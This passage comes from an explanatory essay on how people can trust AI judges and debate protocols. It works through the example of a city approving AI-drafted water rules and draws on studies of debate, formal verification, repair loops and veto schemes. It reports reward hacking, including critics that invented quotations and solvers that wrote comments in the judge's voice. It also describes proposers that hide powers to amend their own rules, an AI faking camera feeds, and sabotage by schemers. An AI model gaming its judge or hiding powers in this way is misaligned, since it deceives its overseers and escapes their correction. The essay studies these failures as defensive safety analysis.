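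The theorem also doesn't show that ordinary training will find the strategies it describes. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained both roles on reading-comprehension questions, starting from a language model with one billion parameters. The agents learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives and the training method, but a model that small, trained for at most 100 rounds, may also have been too weak.

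### Whether debate helps weaker judges

Results from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes them as mixed. Short debates didn't improve human accuracy in 2022. In 2023 and 2024, debate beat *consultancy*, where a single AI argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many human mistakes under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training the debaters raised judge accuracy by four percentage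 points.

Carro and colleagues' own experiments are more relevant to a simulated panel. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges began with a false general belief about the topic. The researchers also instructed some language models to hold a true or false belief, much as one might give a simulated resident a set of opinions.

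| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humans | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, no instructed belief | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no instructed belief | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a true belief | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to hold a false belief | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to hold a false belief | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate produced a statistically significant improvement in human judges' accuracy, and consultancy produced none. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after debate when it had no instructed belief, but the decline was not significant. When it had been told to hold a false belief, debate also made it slightly less accurate, whereas a real person with the same belief might have changed their mind. A simulated resident whose profile says that she trusts automation may therefore dismiss a critic who would have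 persuaded the real resident. Majority voting after the debate brought human groups to 62.5% accuracy, but expanding panels of language models from three to seven members produced no significant improvement.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a critic is useful, using five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In each pair, the stronger model was the debater and the weaker one was the judge. In three pairs, a critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, and the false-positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, adding a critic made no difference. The critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without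 checking them. Letting the two sides reply to each other added nothing, so one good critique provided almost all the benefit.

These judges didn't face debaters that had trained against them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested that case. A model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to solve hard maths problems with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. With a critic that trained alongside the solver, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The stability probably matters more than the higher peak, because developers who lack correct answers can't tell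 when to stop training.

The critic had learned to game the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at great length. Limits of up to 150 words largely fixed this, but they also kept it from explaining subtle errors fully. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because attacking them brought it more reward. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations and wrote in capitals. A city that rewarded its critic for every rejected draft should expect it to object confidently to some sound clauses.

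People respond to style as well. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested 369 people, who judged debates about detective stories with known culprits. The researchers gave one side jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early framing of the case. Together these devices moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. The study was too small to establish an effect for any single device, and it included only versions that had already swayed at least one of six language models.

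### What must hold for debate to give correct approval

UK AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, has sketched a safety case based on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns an AI that does research inside an AI company, and it depends on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best strategies.
2. When they play those strategies, the system gives wrong answers at most a small fraction of the time.
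3. That fraction doesn't grow once the system is in use, which the sketch tries to ensure by continuing to train it.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

The first claim fails if a debater deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a critic might never mention a particular objection, to keep people from learning about it. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to rule this out.

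The second claim requires both a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments and good human input. A simulated person judges the debates, so people must not make large systematic mistakes on the questions they would be asked, and the simulation must not add any of its own. Random errors should average out over training, but a consistent tendency to trust confidently stated statistics won't. UK AISI suggests checking human judgement against known answers in fields like maths, but acknowledges that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers.

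Even good judges can miss a word that changes meaning partway through an argument. Suppose the proposer says that the AI may cut off a district only in an emergency, and that emergencies are rare. In the first subclaim, "emergency" means any drop in pressure below a threshold. In the second, it means an event that an engineer has declared an emergency. A judge who sees only one subclaim will find nothing wrong with it. Some debate protocols let the critic compare subclaims like these, but the prover-estimator protocol doesn't.

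*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that even honest debaters who follow the rules can disclose undesirable information through the transcript. In the water case, a record of past debates could show the next proposer which clauses the panel tends to misread.

The city would have difficulty using this safety case. UK AISI deliberately excludes questions that involve value judgements, and who gets water first in a drought is a value judgement. The fourth claim also assumes that a few errors can do only limited damage, which is plausible for one research answer among many. But if the city approves a single rulebook with a hidden power in it, that one error may do serious damage. UK AISI itself says the argument isn't very strong with current techniques.

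### Turning requirements into something a solver can check

A mathematical solver's verdict doesn't depend on how confident an argument sounds. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate a request into precise constraints and a solver to decide whether an AI agent's actions satisfied them. The input is the user's request and a log of what the agent did. The language model breaks the request into small factual questions. Ordinary software reads simple facts such as prices from the log, and the model extracts the rest. The model then writes the constraints in Dafny, a programming language designed for proofs, and a solver called Z3 returns a verdict of safe or unsafe.

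In their example, a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel booking to start on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a $450 flight that arrives on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The solver confirms that the $750 total is within the budget but rejects the trip because the hotel booking starts a day early.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, FormalJudge was more accurate than the same model judging directly on all three sets of tests. The table gives averages over seven agents.

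| What the test covers | Direct judging | FormalJudge |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unsafe behaviour | 59.9% | 76.2% |
| Breaking the user's constraints | 66.2% | 74.8% |
| Faking results | 65.4% | 93.7% |

A judge with 7 billion parameters also detected more than 90% of deceptive behaviour by agents ten times its size. Some of the gain may come from asking several small questions instead of one big one. Once the facts are fixed numbers, a proof adds little to a simple check, such as whether 750 is less than 800.

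Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes chooses the wrong constraints or extracts the wrong facts. In their Paris example, the model chose the wrong constraint. The user wanted the hotel booking to start on the arrival day, but the constraint requires only that it start no earlier. The solver would therefore accept a hotel booked from 20 March, which satisfies the constraint but would leave the traveller with nowhere to sleep for four nights.

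For the water rules, the city could ask a solver to prove that pressure at every monitoring station stays above a set level in every drought it has modelled. The solver could catch a conflict between two clauses that a tired engineer would miss. It would also approve rules that let every street without a station run dry, because the constraint covers only stations. Clause 31, the one about schedules, could also get through. A constraint that forbids clauses letting the AI amend its rules works only if the language model correctly answers whether clause 31 does so. If the model wrongly answers no, the solver will use that answer to prove that the draft is safe.

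Zhou and colleagues say that their system is immune to persuasion because the solver uses only facts from an agent's actions and their results, not the agent's explanations. This is an advantage when the log records prices and dates. It offers less protection for a rulebook, because the proposer wrote the text from which the language model extracts the facts.

They also let agents revise their work after seeing which constraints they had violated. Claude Opus 4.5's safety score rose from 70.7% to 99.8% in three rounds. That is an excellent result if the constraints express what people want, but if they don't, the agent now has an exact description of which unwanted behavior will pass.

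### An earlier AI as judge, and who vouches for it

Developers might instead rely on an AI they already trust. Kenton and colleagues think that using the previous generation of models to judge the next is a natural way for AI development to proceed. But someone must vouch for the earlier model, and then for whoever vouched for that one. If each generation has a 95% chance of correctly vouching for the next, independently of the others, the chance that ten approvals in a row are all correct is about 60%.

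Formal checking doesn't escape this regress. Zhou and colleagues decided which verdicts were correct by a majority vote of three leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, the judge in their main comparison. FormalJudge's accuracy therefore measures its agreement with other AI judges. UK AISI faces the same problem with its simulated person, which might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the AI in training. AISI suggests showing that the simulation isn't capable of such deception. This is easier to show for a weak model, and a simulated person doesn't need superhuman abilities.

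That suggestion depends on a weak judge being good enough. It might be, given the usual reply to the regress, which is that checking is easier than producing. Irving and colleagues reason this way when they say that a model predicting human verdicts needn't be as smart as the debaters. If they are right, people could carefully examine one weak judge and use it to supervise much stronger systems, without a long chain of approvals.

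The comparison with NP gives limited support for relying on a language model as a judge, because a check in NP is reliable for every input, including one that an adversary chose. If a proposer claims that a number has two particular factors, for example, the checker multiplies them, and wrong factors never give the right product. A language model may be better at recognising good answers than at writing them and still approve a few bad ones, and a proposer that tailors its output to the judge will search for those.

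Kenton and colleagues' training run without a critic tests this directly. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, slightly more than the solver could at the start, but its verdicts became less accurate as training went on. The solver began adding comments in the voice of the judge or of a critic, which appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it stopped checking carefully. Dividing solutions into numbered steps, which made them look easier to check, led to a lower peak in performance and a rapid decline.

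The experiment is a slightly unfair test of the reply, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, which is harder than only spotting a flaw. Even after finding a flaw in the reasoning, it might still have had to solve the problem itself. But Wang's judges, most of which were larger than the models they judged, also approved more and more wrong answers during training. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise and are also better critics.

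A better critic may not be enough if it can't convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with access to the correct answers, and it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones much faster than it learned to convince the judge.

For the water rules, an older AI that the city had used for years would probably reject a draft that openly let the system amend itself. But it might well miss the same power in the clause about schedules, especially if the proposer had practised on a copy of the older AI. If both models had learned from similar data, the older AI might also overlook the same loopholes as the proposer.

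Checking is easier than producing, and this difference is most useful for loopholes. It is hard to think of a drought in which streets without monitoring stations run dry, but once a critic describes one, an ordinary hydraulic simulation can confirm it. The city could therefore require every objection to include a scenario that software can run. This would make objections much harder to fake and reduce the panel's reliance on the critic's style. It would not make approval similarly reliable, because a draft with no successful objections may be sound or may just have had a poor critic.

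## When adjusting the judge after a failure is sound

If a critic finds a drought scenario in which an approved draft leaves half the city without water, the city will want to throw out the draft and also change the panel that approved it. Otherwise the panel will keep the same blind spot, and the next proposer may well find it. After changing the panel, the city has to decide whether the change fixed anything beyond that one case.

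### The repair loop

Written as an algorithm, repair has five steps:

1. Search for a draft that the judge approves although it fails the intended standard.
2. Work out why the judge approved it.
3. Change the judge.
4. Try the changed judge on a held-out test.
5. Search again, with a proposer that has had time to adapt to the changed judge. If this turns up a new failure, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

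AI developers already apply similar loops to whole systems. In 2025, Anthropic described one called Bumpers. Developers look for warning signs of misalignment, go back to an earlier stage of training when they find some, and repeat until the system is well aligned as far as they can tell. They continue to monitor it after release. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why the problem is so hard. The approach rests partly on the hypothesis that the warning signs are fairly likely to disappear after a reasonably small number of rounds.

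A loop of searching for failures and repairing the judge stops when the search finds nothing, which can happen because the judge is good or because the search is weak, so each repair has to be assessed separately. A repair is sound if it fixes the whole kind of failure the example belongs to, introduces fewer failures than it removes, and does both on a held-out test.

Adjusting the judge can easily open a new gap by accident. Suppose the city requires every draft to include a signed statement that it gives the AI no power to amend its own rules. The simulated engineers may start to rely on the statement and read the clauses less carefully. A proposer that used to need a dull clause about schedules to get such a power past them could then do it with just a false statement.

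A repair can also make the judge too strict, which increases the reward for the answers it still accepts. Under the formula for the maths training runs, if a repair cuts accepted answers from five in eight to two in eight, each exploit that still works counts 2.2 times as much.

### Cases, surface features and mechanisms

Suppose the panel approved clause 31, on routine schedule updates, without noticing that it lets the AI amend its own rules. The city could block this one case by rejecting any draft that contains the exact clause. It could block a surface feature by rejecting any clause that mentions updating schedules. Or it could decide that the underlying mechanism was the panel's habit of judging clauses by their headings, without asking what the AI could do under them. It might then require a list of every setting the AI may change, have software push each setting to its extremes in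 a simulated drought, and show the panel the results.

| Next draft | Case blocked | Feature blocked | Mechanism blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 31 again, word for word | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| The same power, called "periodic revision of timetables" | Approves | Approves | Rejects |
| A committee appointed by the AI may amend the rules | Approves | Approves | May approve |
| A harmless clause on updating the billing schedule | Approves | Rejects | Approves |

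Even the best of these repairs may not cover the committee, because appointing someone isn't a setting that software can push to an extreme. The city identified a real mechanism but described it too narrowly.

One failure is rarely enough to identify the cause. The panel might have missed clause 31 because of its heading, its position near the end, its technical wording, or because the power follows only when the clause is read with clause 4. With a simulated panel, unlike a real one, the city can change one of these at a time and ask for a fresh vote as often as it likes. If the panel still misses the power when it appears in clause 2 under an alarming heading, neither the position nor the heading explains the failure.

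The city could train the judge on examples instead of writing a rule, and hope it learns the general lesson. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives the example of a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid it to break white vases, so it breaks a blue one, then a red one. The post suggests giving the robot all these prohibitions as examples and having it infer what they have in common. It points out that even the first prohibition takes some learning, because the robot has to recognise white vases in every room and every light.

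Commenters disagreed about how far this would work, and the author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post. One commenter was optimistic because neural networks tend to learn simple rules first, and "don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases". Another replied that the unwanted rule is sometimes the simpler one. For example, if people reward an AI by pressing a button, "rewards come from the button" fits the data very well. The water panel has this problem because "reject drafts that mention schedules" is much simpler than "reject drafts that let the AI extend its powers". A thousand training examples that all mention schedules could therefore produce only the surface repair.

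### Removing the largest blind spot first

Exposure, the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step, can show whether a series of repairs is making progress. Suppose the panel has five blind spots with exposures of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, and each repair completely removes the largest. The proposer may keep writing as before, or it may shift its effort to the remaining blind spots. In the second case, suppose the remaining exposures double after each repair.

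| Repairs made | Total exposure, proposer unchanged | Total exposure, proposer shifts | Largest blind spot, proposer shifts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 15 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 14 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 12 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Four perfect repairs remove 97% of the exposure if the proposer doesn't adapt, and just under half if it does. If it adapts, all the remaining exposure comes from a blind spot that seemed negligible at the start.

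The fifth repair solves the problem because the list has only five entries. If the list continued in the same pattern to 50 entries, the total would start at almost exactly 16 and still be 15.98 after 40 repairs, with almost all the progress coming at the very end. Nobody knows how long the real list is, so a city that has made 40 repairs without much improvement can't tell whether to make ten more or give up on the approach.

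How quickly the proposer shifts matters as much as the length of the list. Each blind spot in the example has half the exposure of the one before, so if the remaining exposures double after each repair, the largest stays at 8. If they grew by only 50% each time, the largest would fall from 8 to 6, then 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5. If they tripled, it would rise to 12, 18, 27 and 40.5. The tripling can't continue forever, because the proposer can't collect more rewards from a blind spot per step than it writes drafts.

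Repairing blind spots one at a time can fail when there are too many of them, even if the proposer never adapts. A thousand blind spots with exposures of 0.0155 each also add up to 15.5, and 500 repairs would remove only half of that. The city would need a repair that closes hundreds of them at once, which is possible only if they share a cause.

Exposure also counts every undeserved approval equally. The blind spot with an exposure of 8 might concern missing repair times, while the one with an exposure of 0.5 lets the AI rewrite its rules. If the second does 100 times as much damage per approval, fixing it is about six times as urgent.

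### What clean tests establish

Suppose that after a repair, the outside team writes 300 drafts with concealed powers, drawn at random from all the kinds it knows how to write, and the panel rejects every one. If the panel's false-positive rate on such drafts were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the city can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%.

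For n tests, solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Three thousand clean tests therefore give an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate.

Passing 300 clean tests gives less protection than it seems to. If the panel's false-positive rate is 1%, a proposer that submits random flawed drafts of the kinds used in the tests has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved within 299 attempts. So 300 clean tests can't rule out a rate at which at least one of 300 attempts would very likely succeed. To keep the chance of any success below 5% over 1,000 attempts, the rate has to be below about 1 in 20,000, and showing that takes about 60,000 clean tests.

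Even those figures assume that the proposer draws its drafts from the same pool as the testers, which a proposer that searches for a way past the panel doesn't do. Suppose one in 10,000 of the outside team's drafts would use a trick that the panel always misses. Three hundred tests have a 97% chance of never including it. Once the proposer finds the trick, it can use it in every draft, and the panel will approve them all, even though the bound was correct for the testers' drafts.

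A better test of a repaired judge includes a search for failures by people or models that know about the repair and get at least as many attempts as the proposer will have. If they find none, that is evidence that the judge can withstand searches of roughly that strength, but a formula like 3/n can't convert it into a failure rate.

A held-out test also loses its value once people use it to choose repairs. MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives a numerical example about training whole AI systems. Developers have a list of ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned AI. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developers pick an idea at random, train an AI with it and discard the AI if it fails the test, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. They need five or six tries on average to get an AI that passes.

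Suppose they instead train the AI to pass the test, and a slight change is always enough to turn a failure into a pass. MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%, because training will mostly turn detectable misalignment into undetectable misalignment. He compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. This works on passers-by, but not if a poster has already told them about the prize and the sentence.

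The same distinction applies to a judge. A city that discards a failed repair and tries an unrelated one can still learn something from the test, but it learns much less if it adjusts the same repair until it passes. MacDermott concedes that real developers fall between the two, since they use past scores to decide what to try next. One commenter added that ideas tend to succeed or fail together, so trying another one may not help much. Keeping tests in reserve also has drawbacks. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some checks are more useful in training, and that the choice of what to hold back affects the resources needed for retraining. The city could reasonably give its engineers some of the outside team's drafts to learn from and keep the rest sealed, replacing each batch once anyone has used it for repairs.

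### The nearest unblocked strategy

Yudkowsky thought that repairs would keep failing even when each one worked as intended. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty of −100 for administering heroin, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it starts to design a new one. They forbid it to force any psychoactive drug on people. It then considers building a separate machine or paying humans to do so, and finally running an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

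After the last repair the AI goes back to the garbage, and all seems well. It keeps improving until the programmers can no longer edit it, and then it notices that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

Forbidding the option that a search ranked first leaves the search's criterion unchanged, so the next choice is likely to be something very similar that falls just outside the prohibition. Arbital gives three preconditions for this problem: the AI is searching for whatever satisfies some criterion, the options are too varied for people to describe every option similar to the one they blocked, and people can't specify exactly what they value. In noughts and crosses, people can forbid the centre square and be certain that no other square is equivalent to it. In chess, people can't identify every good move, but they can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program doesn't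 need an endless series of corrections.

A rulebook meets the second and third preconditions, but whether it meets the first depends on the proposer. A proposer whose goal is more control over the pumps will look for another way to get it after the panel learns to reject clause 31. If the proposer wrote clause 31 by mistake, it has no reason to do this, though training on the panel's score could still lead it to a similar clause.

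Arbital notes that people behave like this too. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, another that is barely legal often replaces it. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gave the example of Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. When the rules changed, Eurisko several times found a strategy close to the one the new rules banned.

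The story also shows why a clean test result can go out of date. Each repair stopped the behaviour the AI could plan at the time, so a test then would have found no problem. The next failure appeared when the AI could think of more options. The city would therefore have to repeat its tests whenever it upgraded the proposer, even if the panel had not changed.

Arbital recommends listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. The city could accept only clauses of 40 types that its engineers have examined and reject everything else, including any new kind of clause a proposer invents, which a list of prohibitions would have let through. The city would also lose good rules that nobody anticipated, and two permitted clauses may still do something harmful together.

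Christiano largely agreed in the comments. A system that maximises some goal except where an improvised penalty forbids it looked "totally doomed" to him, but he took this as a reason not to build such systems and expected sensible researchers to work on other designs. Yudkowsky suspected that Christiano's own approval-directed agents would turn out to maximise something over a wide range of options once someone worked out the details. This is the disagreement that matters for the repair loop, because closing the proposer's most common errors may be enough if it makes a limited search with no strong aim, but is poor protection if it searches very widely for approval.

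### Failures that nobody notices

The programmers in the happiness story see each bad plan before the AI carries it out. A repair loop needs this, because it can't start until someone recognises a failure. John Wentworth illustrates this point in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) with an imaginary software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors. Customers still have the same problems, but the company no longer hears about them and can't fix them.

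Wentworth thinks training on human feedback has the same effect, because the mistakes that survive it are the ones people overlook. In one of the alignment failures he considers more likely, an organisation sees early problems and trains until it no longer sees them, but has only made them harder to notice. A city that repairs its panel only until the engineers stop complaining could do the same.

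Some failures go unnoticed because nobody asks about them. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised. Its user never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb, and testing it as a generator wouldn't reveal that. Other failures take too long to appear. Laboratory tests of leaded petrol showed that engines ran more smoothly, but the harm took decades to become clear. Similarly, if following a set of water rules slowly corroded the mains, the reports would still look excellent for years.

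Asking an AI what to look for doesn't entirely solve this. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the procedure is a ritual for seeing distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, even after hearing them argue. He could test the powder, but he would have to make a possible explosive at home by following a stranger's instructions. The city is in much the same position unless it can easily simulate what it is warned about, as it can with a drought.

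Wentworth considers the objection that organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that twentieth-century humans could not easily have caused extinction. That is a reasonable reply about extinction, but organisations with bad incentives do fix many faults, so the objection still counts against a more general pessimism about repair. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) asks whether people could start with a fairly obedient AI and carefully work towards one that fully accepts correction, but it says that attempting this with a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

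The argument is strongest when the people whose approval drives the training also report its failures, and weaker when there is a separate source of failure reports. Software engineers sometimes plant known faults in a program to see how many their tests catch, and the city could do this with its reviewers. Suppose it plants 50 concealed powers in drafts that the panel has approved, and the reviewers find 30 of them along with 12 that nobody planted. If the planted powers are as hard to spot as the others, the reviewers find about 60% of each kind, so the drafts probably contained about 20 unplanted ones, and about eight are still hidden. The city would then know that the loop is missing something. This method won't reveal kinds of failure that the people planting the faults couldn't imagine, and those are likely to be harder to spot.

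### Looking for failures on paper

Christiano looks for failures in AI training methods before anyone uses them to build a system. He proposes a method, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. One such story is enough to reject the method, even if the events in it are unlikely. He then looks for a method that would avoid that failure.

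Christiano considers three proposals in turn. In the first, people watch predicted videos of what a plan will lead to, and the AI chooses plans whose videos look good. This fails if the AI finds a plan to take over the cameras and show a pleasant fiction. The second proposal adds AI assistants that point out consequences people would miss. But the AI may have learned about the world through a long process that nobody can break into pieces for the assistants to check, so it may know what is happening off camera when they don't. The third is to look for a description of the world that people can understand and that predicts the videos equally well. Christiano objects that an AI might predict the videos from something like a simulation of atoms, and even a person who followed every step would not learn whether someone had tampered with the cameras.

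On closer inspection, he found this last story inconsistent, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains the computer itself. He revised the story to use a less detailed simulation, and it still seemed to defeat the proposal. So the method involves checking failure stories as well as designs, which helps to prevent unnecessary repairs.

Christiano responds to failure differently from the programmers in the heroin example. He asks what made the faked camera images possible, rather than adding a rule against them. If the answer applies to a whole family of designs, he drops them all. If every design fails, he tries to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why the problem can't be solved. This work harms nobody because the failures are imagined, and it is quick because thinking of one way a system could fail is often easier than finding out how it would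 behave in practice.

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. He expected the case for its safety to rest on convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, rather than on a proof. How much evidence those attempts would provide depends on who made them. The attempts would not be random tests, so the 3/n rule doesn't apply, and everyone might overlook the same flaw.

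Bostrom's "parliamentary model", a published proposal for combining people's wishes, shows both the strength and the weakness of working on paper. Delegates for different views negotiate, and in the original version each has a random chance of becoming dictator if they can't agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that a few delegates who want to harm everyone else could gain control under this rule. Suppose they make up 1% of the total, and the harm they would do is 100 times as bad as the best outcome is good. For the other delegates, a failed negotiation is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, so they would do slightly better to give the 1% control of everything in exchange for a promise not to hurt them.

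Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the random dictator. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough to implement the scheme. Cederborg's argument exposed the flaw without causing any harm and led to a repair of the mechanism. But experts had read the proposal without noticing the flaw, and there is no way to know how many similar ones remain.

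Most engineering depends on repairing designs after failures, and it has an excellent record. Engineers in safety-critical industries also look for hazards in advance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because they mostly justify a finished system at deployment, whereas established practice is to use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, the case for trusting a judge should include a record of failures and repairs, and hazard management should continue after the vote.

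The comparison to a corroding bolt is limited because corrosion doesn't adapt to inspection. Computer security is a closer parallel, since attackers search for whatever the last repair left open. Defenders repair their systems constantly but still expect break-ins, so they also try to detect them early and limit the damage.

### Approvals that can be corrected

Repair is a much safer plan if each mistake is small and the city can reverse it. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano considers a setting where no small group of decisions can do much harm. Developers then don't have to anticipate every difficult case, because they can keep retraining the AI on the decisions that arise. If circumstances change, the AI may behave badly for a while, but it will adapt before anything irreversible happens.

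The stakes depend mostly on how much damage one decision can do and how many decisions the AI makes before retraining corrects it. If a bad water rule costs £50,000 a day and the city corrects it within two weeks, the mistake costs at most £700,000. If nobody notices for ten years, the same rule costs over £180 million. So a rule can be high-stakes even if the city could cancel it at any time.

The debate safety case from UK AISI relies on this kind of correction. The AI does research in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back something like a scientific paper. Developers then reset the datacentre and use the paper only if it passes several separate debates. They keep training the AI on the same debate reward throughout. UK AISI assumes that a highly competent schemer chose each remaining error, and argues that sabotage would take more errors than the AI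 can make in one run.

Suppose the AI takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of one per run. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of sabotage in a run is about 0.4% if sabotage requires five of them and 63% if it requires only one. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since an AI that wanted to sabotage the research would concentrate its bad actions in one run. Bad actions could also add up across runs, which is why the datacentre has to be reset and why UK AISI worries that copies of the AI might coordinate without communicating.

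If a few errors can cause great harm, adjusting the judge after a failure would be too late. An AI that had behaved well only during training could do the damage before anyone made the adjustment. UK AISI hopes that developers might one day check and reject candidate actions before the AI takes any, but it hasn't shown that this would be enough.

The city could get closer to the low-stakes case by approving the rules for one district and one month, keeping manual control of the pumps, and making renewal depend on measured pressure in every street. But one of the failures that worry it most, a hidden clause letting the AI amend its own rules, might allow the AI to extend the month, add districts or disconnect the manual controls. The city should therefore make sure it can cancel the rules using hardware and people that no approved clause can affect.

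### A single final veto

Some proposals end with a decision that nobody can correct. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggested that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. The AI would work out these *extrapolated* wishes. Because its programmers might get them badly wrong, he considered appointing a *Last Judge*, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acts and answer only yes or no.

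Limiting the judge to one bit keeps them from redesigning the future to suit themselves. Yudkowsky summed up the rule as forbidding steering wheels but allowing off switches. Even an off switch gives the programmers some control if they can use it repeatedly, since choosing among three designs amounts to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. He thought they should be allowed about three tries and be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen. If the first try failed, he thought they should rethink their whole strategy before the second.

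Arbital's reason has more to do with blind spots. If a team needed a dozen tries, the design that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. The number of tries alone doesn't imply this, since in MacDermott's example an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned whether it was the first or the twelfth. But a long run of failures is evidence that the team's method is bad. Suppose the team is equally likely to have a method that produces a sound design half the time or one that does so 1% of the time, and the judge approves 90% of sound designs and 10% of unsound ones. A design that passes on the first try is 75% likely to be sound, compared with 57% on the third try and 9% on the twelfth. If the team also revises each design to remove whatever the judge objected to, the twelfth is probably even less likely to be sound.

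The judge's task is hard even when the design is sound. Yudkowsky points out that much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800, including things that most people now regard as moral progress. A judge who vetoes whatever seems shocking would therefore block good futures, but expecting to be shocked may lead a judge to approve a bad one. He thought a Last Judge would be difficult to set up safely and left open whether the theory would require one.

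Cederborg, in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, objects to relying on a version in which the person with the veto is also extrapolated. The simplest failure is that the switch doesn't work. Reckless people might also remove it because they are certain their design is right, and careful people might disable it after it has vetoed several designs. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that the switch is faulty and vetoes everything, and expects a working switch to approve half of their designs. After five vetoes, they should put the chance of a fault at 78%. If a rival is about to launch something worse, they might reasonably go ahead without the switch. Yet all five vetoes may have been correct, because the designs shared a mistake that nobody on the team could see.

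His main objection is that even a working veto may belong to the wrong mind. He imagines that the designers mean to extrapolate a man called Steve, but misunderstand what a human mind is and extrapolate something else derived from Steve's neurons. This mind understands exactly what has happened. It approves because it knows it isn't human and feels it has no right to interfere with a human project. Steve wouldn't object either, since he doesn't see what is wrong with the plan. The AI has no reason to intervene, because the same mistaken definitions determine its goals.

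Cederborg argues that trying to prevent this by requiring the extrapolated mind to approve of the procedure that created it could make matters worse, since the requirement favours minds that are content with the procedure, including those that can't see its faults. If the AI's goals depend on a similar procedure with the same hidden assumption, the requirement screens out the judges who would have noticed the problem.

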